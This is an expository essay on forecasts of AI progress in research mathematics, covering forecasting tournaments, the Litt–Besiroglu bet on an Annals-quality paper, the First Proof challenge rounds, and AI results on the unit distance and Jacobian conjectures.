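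Superforecasters and specialists were asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and specialists 8.6%. The specialists' figure is close to Christiano's 8%, which suggests that he was less contrarian than he feared. On this question, the specialists' log score was better than the superforecasters' by log2(8.6/2.3), or about 1.9 bits.

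The specialists also did better on three other AI benchmarks. They assigned the eventual outcome a probability of 21.4% on MATH, against the superforecasters' 9.3%; 25% against 7.2% on MMLU; and 43.5% against 20.1% on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. Including the Olympiad question, their total lead was about six bits, but all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so they do not count as four independent successes.

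Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the specialists were further off. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Specialists may expect more from technology in general, which would explain why they were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate. However, the AI and climate specialists were different people, so the tournament results are not enough to tell whether this is true.

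The specialists' advantage on MATH came partly from knowing about the latest result. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, superforecasters put the 95th percentile of their forecast for 2024 at only 55%. They had missed that Google's model had just scored 50.3%. Their later forecasts were much higher, but Steinhardt still ranked the superforecasters below the specialists, and both groups below Metaculus and himself. He made this comparison in 2023, using Metaculus' newer forecast as a stand-in for the 2024 result. Knowing about recent papers helps in a field that moves this quickly, but a diligent generalist can catch up on them in an afternoon.

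### The panel's odds on a Millennium problem

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys a standing group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Tetlock and Karger, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, a month after the Olympiad results, the institute asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by 2027, 2030 and 2040. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 63 were computer scientists, and most of the others were economists or worked at policy think tanks.

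The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. This time superforecasters almost matched the experts for 2030, with a median of 20.5% against the experts' 20.4%. But the experts differed widely among themselves. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the top tenth gave at least 95% and the bottom tenth gave 10% or less.

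Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems and might do so within a year and a half. Sceptics could cite the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was still "very far away" from anything serious on these problems. The two groups also disagreed about whether existing language models, with better tools, could produce new concepts or only recombine known techniques.

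Several forecasters pointed out that AI was solving fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a research-level benchmark. That argument was out of date within about a year. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of those problems. The score does not affect the other argument, that success on benchmark problems with known answers is a poor guide to success on problems that have occupied people for a century.

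The forecasts depended heavily on the survey's definitions. A problem counted as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepted the solution, which can happen no sooner than two years after publication. AI assistance counted as substantial only if a panel of five specialist mathematicians agreed that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Dan Mayland, who helped to run the survey panel, explains his forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave a 2% chance for 2027 because a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025, only months after the survey, to count by the end of 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, mainly because of Hassabis's statement, and 80% for 2040.

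The median expert's 10% for 2027 is hard to defend under those terms. Many panellists were probably forecasting when AI would solve the mathematics, while others were forecasting when the institute would certify the solution. If so, the 20% for 2030 also mixes the two questions and understates how likely the panel thought a proof was. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave 38% to a different question, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020), which concerns who solves the next problem.

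LEAP has had other problems with wording. For one question about AI's future, panellists had to predict a collective judgement instead of giving their own. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected to how it had reported the answers.

### Forecasts and outcomes

| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals | AI researchers, 2016 | Even chance by about 2059 | Disputed |
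| The same | AI researchers, 2023 | Even chance by about 2045 | Disputed |
| Solve a long-standing open problem without human input | AI researchers, 2023 | Even chance by about 2050 | Met, if the Riemann proof stands and was autonomous |
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best MATH score, June 2025 | Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | Just over 50% | At least 94.8% |
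| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Specialists, 2022 | 8.6% | Yes, July 2025 |
| The same | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | Yes, July 2025 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2027 | LEAP experts, 2025 | 10% | Open, but almost certainly no under the two-year rule |
| The same by 2030 | LEAP experts, 2025 | 20% | Open |
| The same by 2040 | LEAP experts, 2025 | 60% | Open |

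### Which forecasts can anyone score yet?

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from the resolved questions of its 2022 tournament that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Its newer panel might be underestimating AI progress too.

In the panel's defense, many of its questions are still open. A 20% forecast for 2030 cannot yet be shown wrong, and even if the event happens, that alone would not refute the forecast, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Panel members can also change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time the institute returned to a question from the opening round, one about AI's effect on society by 2040.

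The older surveys also need to be read with caution. The 2016 respondents answered more than six years before ChatGPT appeared, so their 2059 forecast shouldn't be presented as what AI researchers now believe. The survey AI Impacts published in September 2026 is the better source for current opinion. The old answers are still a fair test of foresight, because people making decisions in 2016 had only the forecasts available then.

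Scoring long-range forecasts early also introduces a bias. If researchers give an event an even chance of happening by 2050 and it happens in 2026, the mistake is obvious immediately, but if they were too optimistic, nobody can say so with confidence until the 2050s. The long-range forecasts that have already failed will therefore be mostly ones that were too slow.

Questions with a fixed, near date are better evidence because they resolve whether or not the event happens. The Olympiad question and the MATH contest both had such dates, and most forecasters underestimated AI progress there too. The main exceptions are the forecasts that Steinhardt and Metaculus users made in July 2022 for the following June. These were reasonably close to the result, but they covered less than a year, and the forecasters had just seen the record on MATH jump from 7% to 50%.

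## The 2025 bet on a paper fit for the Annals of Mathematics

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu bet on whether AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* by a deadline in 2030. Besiroglu staked $250 that it would, and Litt staked $750 that it would not. The bet concerned much the same ability as AI Impacts' question about publishable theorems, but with a set deadline, a particular journal and an agreed judge. Litt conceded in August 2026, more than three years early, although he thought AI had not yet reached that standard.

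### A nearer target than a medal

The *Annals* is among the most selective journals in pure mathematics. A trader on *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025), Besiroglu's Manifold market about the bet, estimated that the journal publishes around 40 papers a year. At that rate, it publishes about 160 papers in the four years between rounds of Fields Medals, and a typical round has four medals. Litt, who works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI's podcast in early 2026 that he had published one paper in the *Annals* so far, while some mathematicians publish one a year. Most *Annals* papers are therefore well short of Fields-level work, though they are more than most mathematicians ever achieve.

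Solving an old problem isn't enough to get a paper into the *Annals*. Litt and Aaron Landesman settled a question that had been open for 40 years, but didn't publish the result there because the solution wasn't that interesting. Litt suggested that one way to tell whether a proof contains a new idea is to wait five years and see how many other results people have proved with it. A bet's deadline may not leave time for that, in which case somebody has to judge the paper when it appears.

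That is still easier than waiting for a medal, because the judge can compare a manuscript with the journal's recent papers without needing a congress or having to decide whether a machine may receive a prize. Litt and Besiroglu also bet on quality rather than acceptance, so the editors' attitude to machine authors doesn't matter. It does matter for the Metaculus question *When will a computer program be listed as an author*. In January 2025 its 29 forecasters had a median of May 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from July 2025 to February 2037. Those dates are a poor guide to what AI can do, because the editors could refuse to list a program that had done all the work, or list one that had done little.

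### The terms

The bet grew out of a thread that Litt began on X on 9 March 2025 to mock inflated predictions about AI. Litt expected models to do high-quality research within a couple of decades and Besiroglu expected it sooner, according to Be Giant's August 2026 interview with Litt, *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. They disagreed about AI's autonomy from the start. While they were negotiating, Litt wrote that AI would quite likely be involved in an *Annals*-level paper by 2030, but was quite unlikely to produce one on its own.

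Besiroglu set out these terms on Manifold:

- **Ability:** the best AI models of March 2030 can write number theory papers of the quality that the *Annals* published in 2025.
- **Autonomy:** the AI gets no "detailed guidance relevant to the mathematics research". It must do new research, and a paper that merely looks like research doesn't count.
- **Cost:** the AI may use up to $100,000 of inference compute per paper, with no adjustment for inflation. (Inference is the running of a model that a company has already trained.)
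- **Judge:** Litt decides.

Litt's odds of 3:1 imply only that he thought AI's chance was at most 25 per cent, although New Scientist (2026) reported that he had given it "only a 25 per cent chance".

The $100,000 limit was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. It covers only inference, so it excludes the cost of training a new model, which Litt considered important. He argued on the podcast that a person can get to know a new mathematical object by playing with it for months, whereas an AI company would have to train a new model, at enormous cost, to achieve the same familiarity.

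Litt's later descriptions of the bet differ from Besiroglu's. In a February 2026 statement, which Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes at length, he left out number theory and gave the standard as "the best few papers published in 2025". Taken literally, that standard is much harder to meet, because the *Annals* alone publishes dozens of papers a year and several other journals are about as selective. He also replaced the $100,000 with a cost comparable to that of human experts. He was probably paraphrasing from memory, and by August he was again describing the bet as about number theory and 2025 *Annals* papers. The difference hardly matters between two people who trust each other, but it matters more to strangers who have bet on the wording.

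### Once, or again and again?

Besiroglu's terms used the plural "papers", and a trader asked whether one would be enough. Besiroglu answered by pasting in ChatGPT's interpretation of his terms, which was poorly received. Litt then replied that the bet was about a capability, so the AI had to be able to repeat the feat. But he said traders should expect the market to resolve YES if an AI autonomously proved "the Riemann hypothesis or something" before 2030. On the podcast, he explained that he wanted to exclude a system that happened to find one strange counterexample to a major conjecture and then did nothing else of that quality.

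Another trader noticed that "repeatable" could be read in two ways. On the looser reading, a company could qualify by running 2,000 attempts at $100,000 each and getting two *Annals*-level papers, because it succeeded more than once and kept each attempt within the $100,000 budget. But those papers would have cost $100 million apiece. On the stricter reading, the average cost per successful paper must be within the budget. That average is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, so at $2,000 per attempt, at least one attempt in 50 must produce such a paper. Someone who appears to be Litt replied that he favoured the stricter reading, but suggested checking with Besiroglu.

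### The market's price

| Date | Price of YES | Traders | Total volume (play money) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | 63% | 190 | Ṁ250,000 |
| 17 December 2025 | 56% | 197 | Ṁ280,000 |
| 19 April 2026 | 63% | 293 | Ṁ510,000 |

All three prices are far above the 25% at which Litt had bet, but few people set them. Between October and December the number of traders rose by only seven, and the price fell by seven points. Several people bet Ṁ50 each on NO, while individual users placed orders for Ṁ10,000 and Ṁ15,000 of YES at prices between 50% and 56%. Orders that large can stop a price from falling much below 50% even if most traders are sceptical.

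One sceptic who had tried to use AI for mathematics put the probability in single digits because the models made "grievous mistakes" on any question that wasn't standard, and an *Annals* paper might need 25 pages of unfamiliar argument without an error. Another also expected AI to fall short but was reluctant to bet on NO, because AI companies had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake and might conceal how much human guidance their systems had received. If many traders thought this way, the price reflected the chance of a convincing announcement as well as that of the achievement itself.

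Another trader argued that YES would mean the "singularity" was under way. At $100,000 per paper, an AI could match the yearly output of the *Annals* for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce a hundred times as much, which he thought would be worth more than a year of all human mathematics. His argument assumes that an AI able to write some *Annals* papers could write any of them. A user called Bayesian doubted this because only some parts of mathematics are like chess. Bayesian gave AI more than a 70% chance of being competitive with top mathematicians by 2030, but less than a 35% chance of dominating them.

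By April, the judge had announced that he expected to lose. The April price of 63% is surprisingly low given that announcement, but consistent with it, since expecting to lose a bet only means putting the chance of losing above one half.

### From "obviously not" to a concession

After AI won gold at the Olympiad in July 2025, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought AI still lacked much of what many other jobs require, such as long-term planning and consistency, but said some of these problems might be solved soon.

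He was still cautious on Epoch AI's podcast at the start of 2026. He thought the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as an easy or middling Olympiad problem. He said models were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory, and that when he asked them for ideas about an open problem, their answers were almost always nonsense. His probability for the bet was still around 25%, or perhaps a little higher. He also predicted that AI would solve none of the Millennium Prize Problems autonomously within ten years.

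By February Litt expected to lose. Moving from 25% to anything above 50% more than triples the odds, a big change in so short a time. Litt played down the change, writing that he had moved his dates gradually over the year and that a few years made little difference to the long-term future of mathematics. But he admitted that he had misjudged the models that already existed, "let alone near-future models", and that this had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content. He also told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that AI had performed better than he expected on First Proof, a test made from unpublished research.

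In the February statement, Litt was still unsure whether AI could do some things, such as invent a new technique or make an argument that would not be routine for the right expert. His hardest examples were inventing the definitions of the scheme and the perfectoid space, which reshaped algebraic geometry. He conceded that he might not be able to invent such a definition himself, and he doubted that any part of mathematical research would always be beyond AI.

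Over the next few months, AI produced results that impressed him more. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that he thought AI was changing mathematics even by solving easy problems. In May, he called OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry, the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. In July, AI produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reported that he responded with a post at two in the morning saying he couldn't stop laughing.

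On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) announced that an early version of the company's Astra model had produced ten results on long-standing open problems. Litt conceded the bet within about a week. He told Be Giant that an AI paper of the required kind "still has not happened", but that he expected one very soon.

He gave two reasons for having been wrong. The models had acquired abilities they lacked in 2025 much more easily than he had expected, and they turned out not to need some of those abilities. In 2025 they already knew far more than any mathematician. A person with that knowledge would almost certainly have been doing very good mathematics, so he inferred that the models were missing something important. He still thinks they lack many human skills, but that their superhuman ones can make up for it.

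He had also assumed that an AI able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any *Annals* paper. He now says that this is "definitely not true" and that AI's best work covers a "fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do, which is close to what Bayesian had argued on Manifold. The concession therefore settled less than the two men had intended, since they had meant the bet to stand in for the question of whether the best models would be better than top mathematicians at research in general. Litt had already told Epoch AI that the bet was "a very poor proxy" for that question. Some colleagues produce *Annals* papers far more cheaply than he does, but he can prove theorems that they can't, and the same might be true of an AI with its own style.

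He remained hopeful about mathematics after losing, at least at first. In the same August interview, he suggested that an "amazing growth period" might be starting, since only mathematicians could read and use the new proofs. Later that month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as seeing "a chance" of a world with no high-quality mathematical research, in which human expertise is "totally lost". Both are possibilities rather than forecasts, and he gave no numbers for either.

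### Do the results of 2026 meet the terms?

The bet concerns the best models of March 2030, but a system that meets the terms in 2026 settles it unless the ability disappears by then. Number theory is the first obstacle. Litt could have waited if he had insisted on his own field, because the unit distance result is geometry and none of OpenAI's ten August results is mainly number theory, going by the list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The closest are probably a bound on the volume of convex bodies that contain a single whole-number point in their interior, and a result about how hard it is to find the nearest point of a lattice. The others include results on sphere packing, error-correcting codes, infinite groups and networks.

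The August results look very good on cost. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz quotes this as the total for all ten solutions, while Willison (2026) took it as the price of each. Either way, the cost per solution is far below the $100,000 budget, but it excludes failed attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success, and Willison noted that it had not disclosed how many. Astra could fail 49 times for every success and stay within the budget at $2,000 per attempt, or 499 times at $200. The ten results would therefore probably pass even the stricter test of cost, unless Astra is much more expensive to run than Sol or the company tried an enormous number of problems.

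OpenAI can also spend far more when it wants a famous result. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, cites reporting that OpenAI spent millions on its September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. That solution would have failed the bet's conditions on both cost and field.

The model's autonomy is harder to check from outside OpenAI. OpenAI chose the problems, and people then worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. Choosing a problem is probably not "detailed guidance", though it takes taste, and Litt regards asking the right question as a large part of mathematics. Help with the writing matters more if the bet is about papers than if it is about proofs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, complained in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics* that OpenAI had revealed little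 about its methods. Other people have since obtained one of the ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups, from two models that were already public. This makes a hidden human contribution less likely, but those people knew which problem to try, and they may have learned from the announcement that an answer could be found.

The Jacobian counterexample has the opposite weakness. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki said it was "not a one-line prompt", because searching for such a counterexample takes insight. It is also the kind of isolated counterexample that Litt meant his repeatability rule to exclude.

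*Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript of 4 September, names GPT-6 Astra as its author, "prompted by Romyar Sharifi". Number theory is the right field for the bet, but a smaller bound isn't necessarily enough for an *Annals* paper. The *Annals* published Yitang Zhang's breakthrough proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, and James Maynard's new method, but a large collaboration's reduction of that distance to 246 appeared elsewhere. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* describes a similar case from Terence Tao, in which a young mathematician, Stadlmann, published a proof about prime gaps and several AI companies announced stronger bounds within days. The companies may have needed little human guidance at that stage, but they had her proof to build on.

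The best candidate is a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI said on 6 October that one of its models had found the proof. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called it "a colossal shock" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* and said he had never expected to see a proof in his lifetime. If the proof holds up, it indisputably meets the bet's conditions on quality and field. Whether it passes depends on what OpenAI spent and how much its mathematicians helped. Repeatability looks like less of a problem than it did in August, because AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September, though nobody has had time to work out how many of the solutions are of *Annals* quality.

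The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November, is the example Litt gave of a single result that would be enough. But Litt specified that AI had to produce the result "autonomously", and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces Alpöge's statement that he guided the model to the right setting before it outpaced him. There is also no paper in the ordinary sense. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code, and his attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. On a literal reading, the proof therefore falls outside the exception, but it would be perverse to cite it as evidence that AI will still be unable to write a good number theory paper in 2030.

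### A bettor as his own judge

Litt alone decided whether a paper was good enough, and he stood to lose $750 if he ruled against himself. A mathematician in that position can easily cheat without quite noticing, by deciding that a problem must have been easy once a machine has solved it. Litt described this temptation on the podcast, and his remedy was to ask whether he would be excited if a person had written the same proof. He had also promised on Manifold to give Besiroglu the win if the outcome was unclear, for instance if AI wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others.

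Any bias in his decision to concede ran against his financial interest, so he can't be accused of clinging to a technicality. Conceding meant losing $750 for certain. If p is the chance that AI meets the terms by March 2030, waiting would have cost him 750p − 250(1 − p) = 1,000p − 250 dollars on average. Even at p = 95% that is $700, and he would have kept the money for another three and a half years. The difference is small enough that his reputation for fairness was probably worth more to him.

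Other market creators avoid this conflict of interest. The PhD student who wrote Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems* promised not to bet on it because he or she would be the judge. Barring the judge from betting is fairer, but it would have defeated the purpose of a wager between two people who disagreed, and few outsiders are competent to judge a number theory paper. A panel of number theorists with no stake would have been better still, but hard to recruit for a bet with $1,000 in the pot.

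Traders on Manifold can disagree about whether the concession settles the market. Those who hold YES can argue that it does, because the market depends on Litt's judgment and he has given it. Those who hold NO can answer that he judged only what will happen, since he said in August that it had not happened yet. The distinction also affects how the earlier forecasts are scored. If AI meets the terms by March 2030, the market's 63% in October 2025 will beat Litt's 25% by log2(0.63/0.25), or about 1.3 bits. For now, the concession is a new forecast by a well-informed mathematician, and the earlier forecasts can't yet be scored.

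## Research-level milestones: First Proof, the unit distance problem and the Jacobian conjecture

Much of what changed Litt's mind in 2026 involved problems harder than an Olympiad question and easier than a Millennium Prize Problem. Milestones in that range are hard to define in advance. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template for predicting them, in which "some AI tools" will, "at some expense" and "with some level of human supervision", accomplish "some research-level mathematical tasks". Anyone who wants to bet has to replace each "some" with a name or a number. Litt specified few of these details when he predicted, early in 2026, that AI would soon resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures. In April, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, listed ten of them and expected AI to make progress on a couple eventually. The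 First Proof project was more specific, with a fixed set of questions and a deadline.

### Ten unpublished questions

First Proof began as an experiment by eleven mathematicians who thought existing tests revealed little about AI's ability to do research. On 5 February 2026 they published ten questions from their own work and gave everybody until the end of 13 February to answer them with AI. They had already proved each result in about five pages or fewer, and had posted the proofs only in encrypted form. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of the questions were lemmas, or intermediate steps in longer papers, and that many were too minor to publish alone. Answering all ten correctly would still have been a much smaller achievement than a paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

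OpenAI's system appears to have proved five of the ten problems, and Google's system, Aletheia, appears to have proved six. Both solved problems 5, 9 and 10. Only OpenAI's solved 4 and 6, only Aletheia solved 2, 7 and 8, and neither solved 1 or 3. Problem 7 had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book, and Aletheia used about ten times as much computation on it as on anything it had solved before.

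Google's proof of problem 8 divided the experts. The problem asks whether a certain kind of surface, built from flat faces in four-dimensional space, can always be smoothed. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that three outside specialists approved the proof before the deadline, but a mathematician at Google had doubts, so the team asked more people. Five of seven called it correct. None of the seven found an error, but they disagreed about whether one sketchy step, which extends the smoothing from the corners along the edges, needed only the minor revisions a journal might request. OpenAI first thought its proof of problem 2 was probably right, but concluded that it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary.

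The two companies also meant different things by letting the system work alone. Google's staff pasted in the questions and judged the answers, with no exchange in between. They ran two versions of Aletheia and picked the better answer to each problem, which gave them more correct answers than either version had alone (four for one and five for the other). OpenAI's staff intervened more. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), they sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of a few attempts on some problems. The model was still in training. It solved two problems at the start and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued.

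Public models did much worse. They had proved two of the ten in the organisers' own trials, and outsiders who linked several models together managed only one more, Scientific American reported in March. Litt told the magazine that he had expected "maybe two to three" clearly correct solutions from public models, which was accurate, though he said so only once the results were coming in. The models that he couldn't use himself exceeded his expectations. He also complained that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with the eight solutions.

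### Two rounds with referees

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves and accepted only systems built on public models. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 mathematicians refereed 39 proofs without knowing which system had written each one. At least one of the four systems produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. The best single system got six or seven, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The score can't be compared directly with February's because these problems were chosen to be difficult for AI. Leading public models had failed at all ten in half-hour trials beforehand.

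The referees' reports are more informative than the score. One system impressed the referees by solving a problem about random processes with a different approach from the human authors'. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at a problem set by the geometer Larry Guth relied on a theorem it cited from one of Guth's own papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. Three systems solved a problem of Richard Schwartz's by adapting his earlier paper without giving him proper credit, and two of them even copied its labels. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempts at all ten problems cost $117 in total, while a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent $4,799 on a program that called the same model many times.

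In the third round, whose solutions came out on 14 October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems and ProofCouncil, an academic team's system, solved nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A system based on Claude Opus 5.5 solved three and declined to answer five. Each round had new problems, so the scores are not a sound basis for a trend line. Still, all the outside attempts in February had solved three problems between them, and eight months later ProofCouncil solved nine with no human help during the test.

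### Problems with and without an answer key

For Epoch AI's FrontierMath, specialists wrote several hundred unpublished problems that would take an expert hours or days. Each answer is a number or a formula, so a computer can mark it. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that this format also suits reinforcement learning, in which a company trains a model by rewarding correct answers. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. Astra later scored 97.6% on the corrected set, and QbitAI reported that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the strongest systems.

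Most of the FrontierMath set made from Erdős's problems, by contrast, remains open. The people who wrote the Tier 4 problems knew all the answers, so every problem was within human reach. Some open problems, however, need an idea that no one has had, while others have stayed open only because few people tried them, and it is hard to tell beforehand which are which.

Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, and the first ones AI solved were mostly neglected. The first solution to surprise specialists came in April 2026, when Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve problem 1196. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Earlier attempts began by restating the problem in terms of probability. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that ChatGPT kept the original terms, and that its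 proof still revealed a link between them and probability. A collaborator of Price's then had the proof checked in Lean.

By then some people had concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and had stayed open for lack of attention. Bloom published his "Top 10 Erdős Problems" on 16 April partly to correct this view, and one of the ten was resolved a month later.

### How often can points be one unit apart?

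The unit distance problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n. A large grid with a spacing of one-fifth of a unit gives more. Each point away from the edge has 12 others exactly one unit away: four along the grid lines and eight at the far corner of a 3-4-5 triangle. Each pair includes two points, so the total is about 6n pairs.

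Erdős showed in 1946 that choosing better distances as the grid grows gives at least n^(1 + c/log log n) such pairs among n points, for some constant c > 0. This outgrows every fixed multiple of n, but the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0 the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Nobody could prove this, and the best upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

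In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart. The first explicit value of ε was about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised it to 0.014114, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026).

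The construction starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The arithmetic of these numbers determines which distances occur often. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes. OpenAI's model instead fixed the primes and used larger and larger number systems. Each of these systems corresponds to a grid in a space of many dimensions, and the proof projects that grid onto the plane.

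Let f measure the size of the number system. The construction produces n ≤ A^f points, and on average each has at least B^f others at distance one, where A and B are fixed numbers greater than 1. So the average point has at least n^ε neighbours at distance one, with ε = log B/log A. The gain comes from ε staying the same as f grows. The difficult part is finding arbitrarily large number systems for which A and B stay fixed. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build suitable ones in the 1960s, for reasons unrelated to the unit distance problem.

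### Who checked it, and who did the work

OpenAI's researchers asked Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory involved, and he was soon convinced that it was correct. He and eight other mathematicians then wrote their own shorter version, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), with a personal comment from each. They state that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, called the conjecture the first famous open problem that AI had solved with no human intervention beyond training the model and setting the problem.

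That makes it autonomous under most definitions if OpenAI's account is right, but outsiders couldn't run the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that when OpenAI later released 722 manuscripts and said a single prompt had produced nearly all of them, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advised treating such claims "as unverified" until others could replicate them.

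*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a near-replication of the unit distance result. Its system ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access and arrived at the same central idea. First Proof's organisers had already used Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, so the model is unlikely to have learned the solution in training. However, the output was a 22-page draft, and the team chose the problem after hearing that it had been solved. The result is better evidence that a model could find the idea alone than it is for any particular account of what happened at OpenAI.

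The choice of problems also matters. Litt observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far had come from working through whole lists of problems and solving a few. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warned that a single success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tries to correct for this by testing language models on a random sample of conjectures that mathematicians have published, which is a better basis for estimating a success rate than a list of successes.

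### Three points with one image

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials, such as x²y + 3z, to send each point to another. With three coordinates, a map consists of three polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes volume near a point. If this number isn't zero, the map can be undone near that point. The conjecture, which goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original map everywhere.

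On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with Claude, the company's model. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes it out. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map would have an inverse if the conjecture were true. But it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The first point takes seconds to check, because the three lines reduce to z, 0 and 0 when x = y = 0. The other two take a few minutes by hand.

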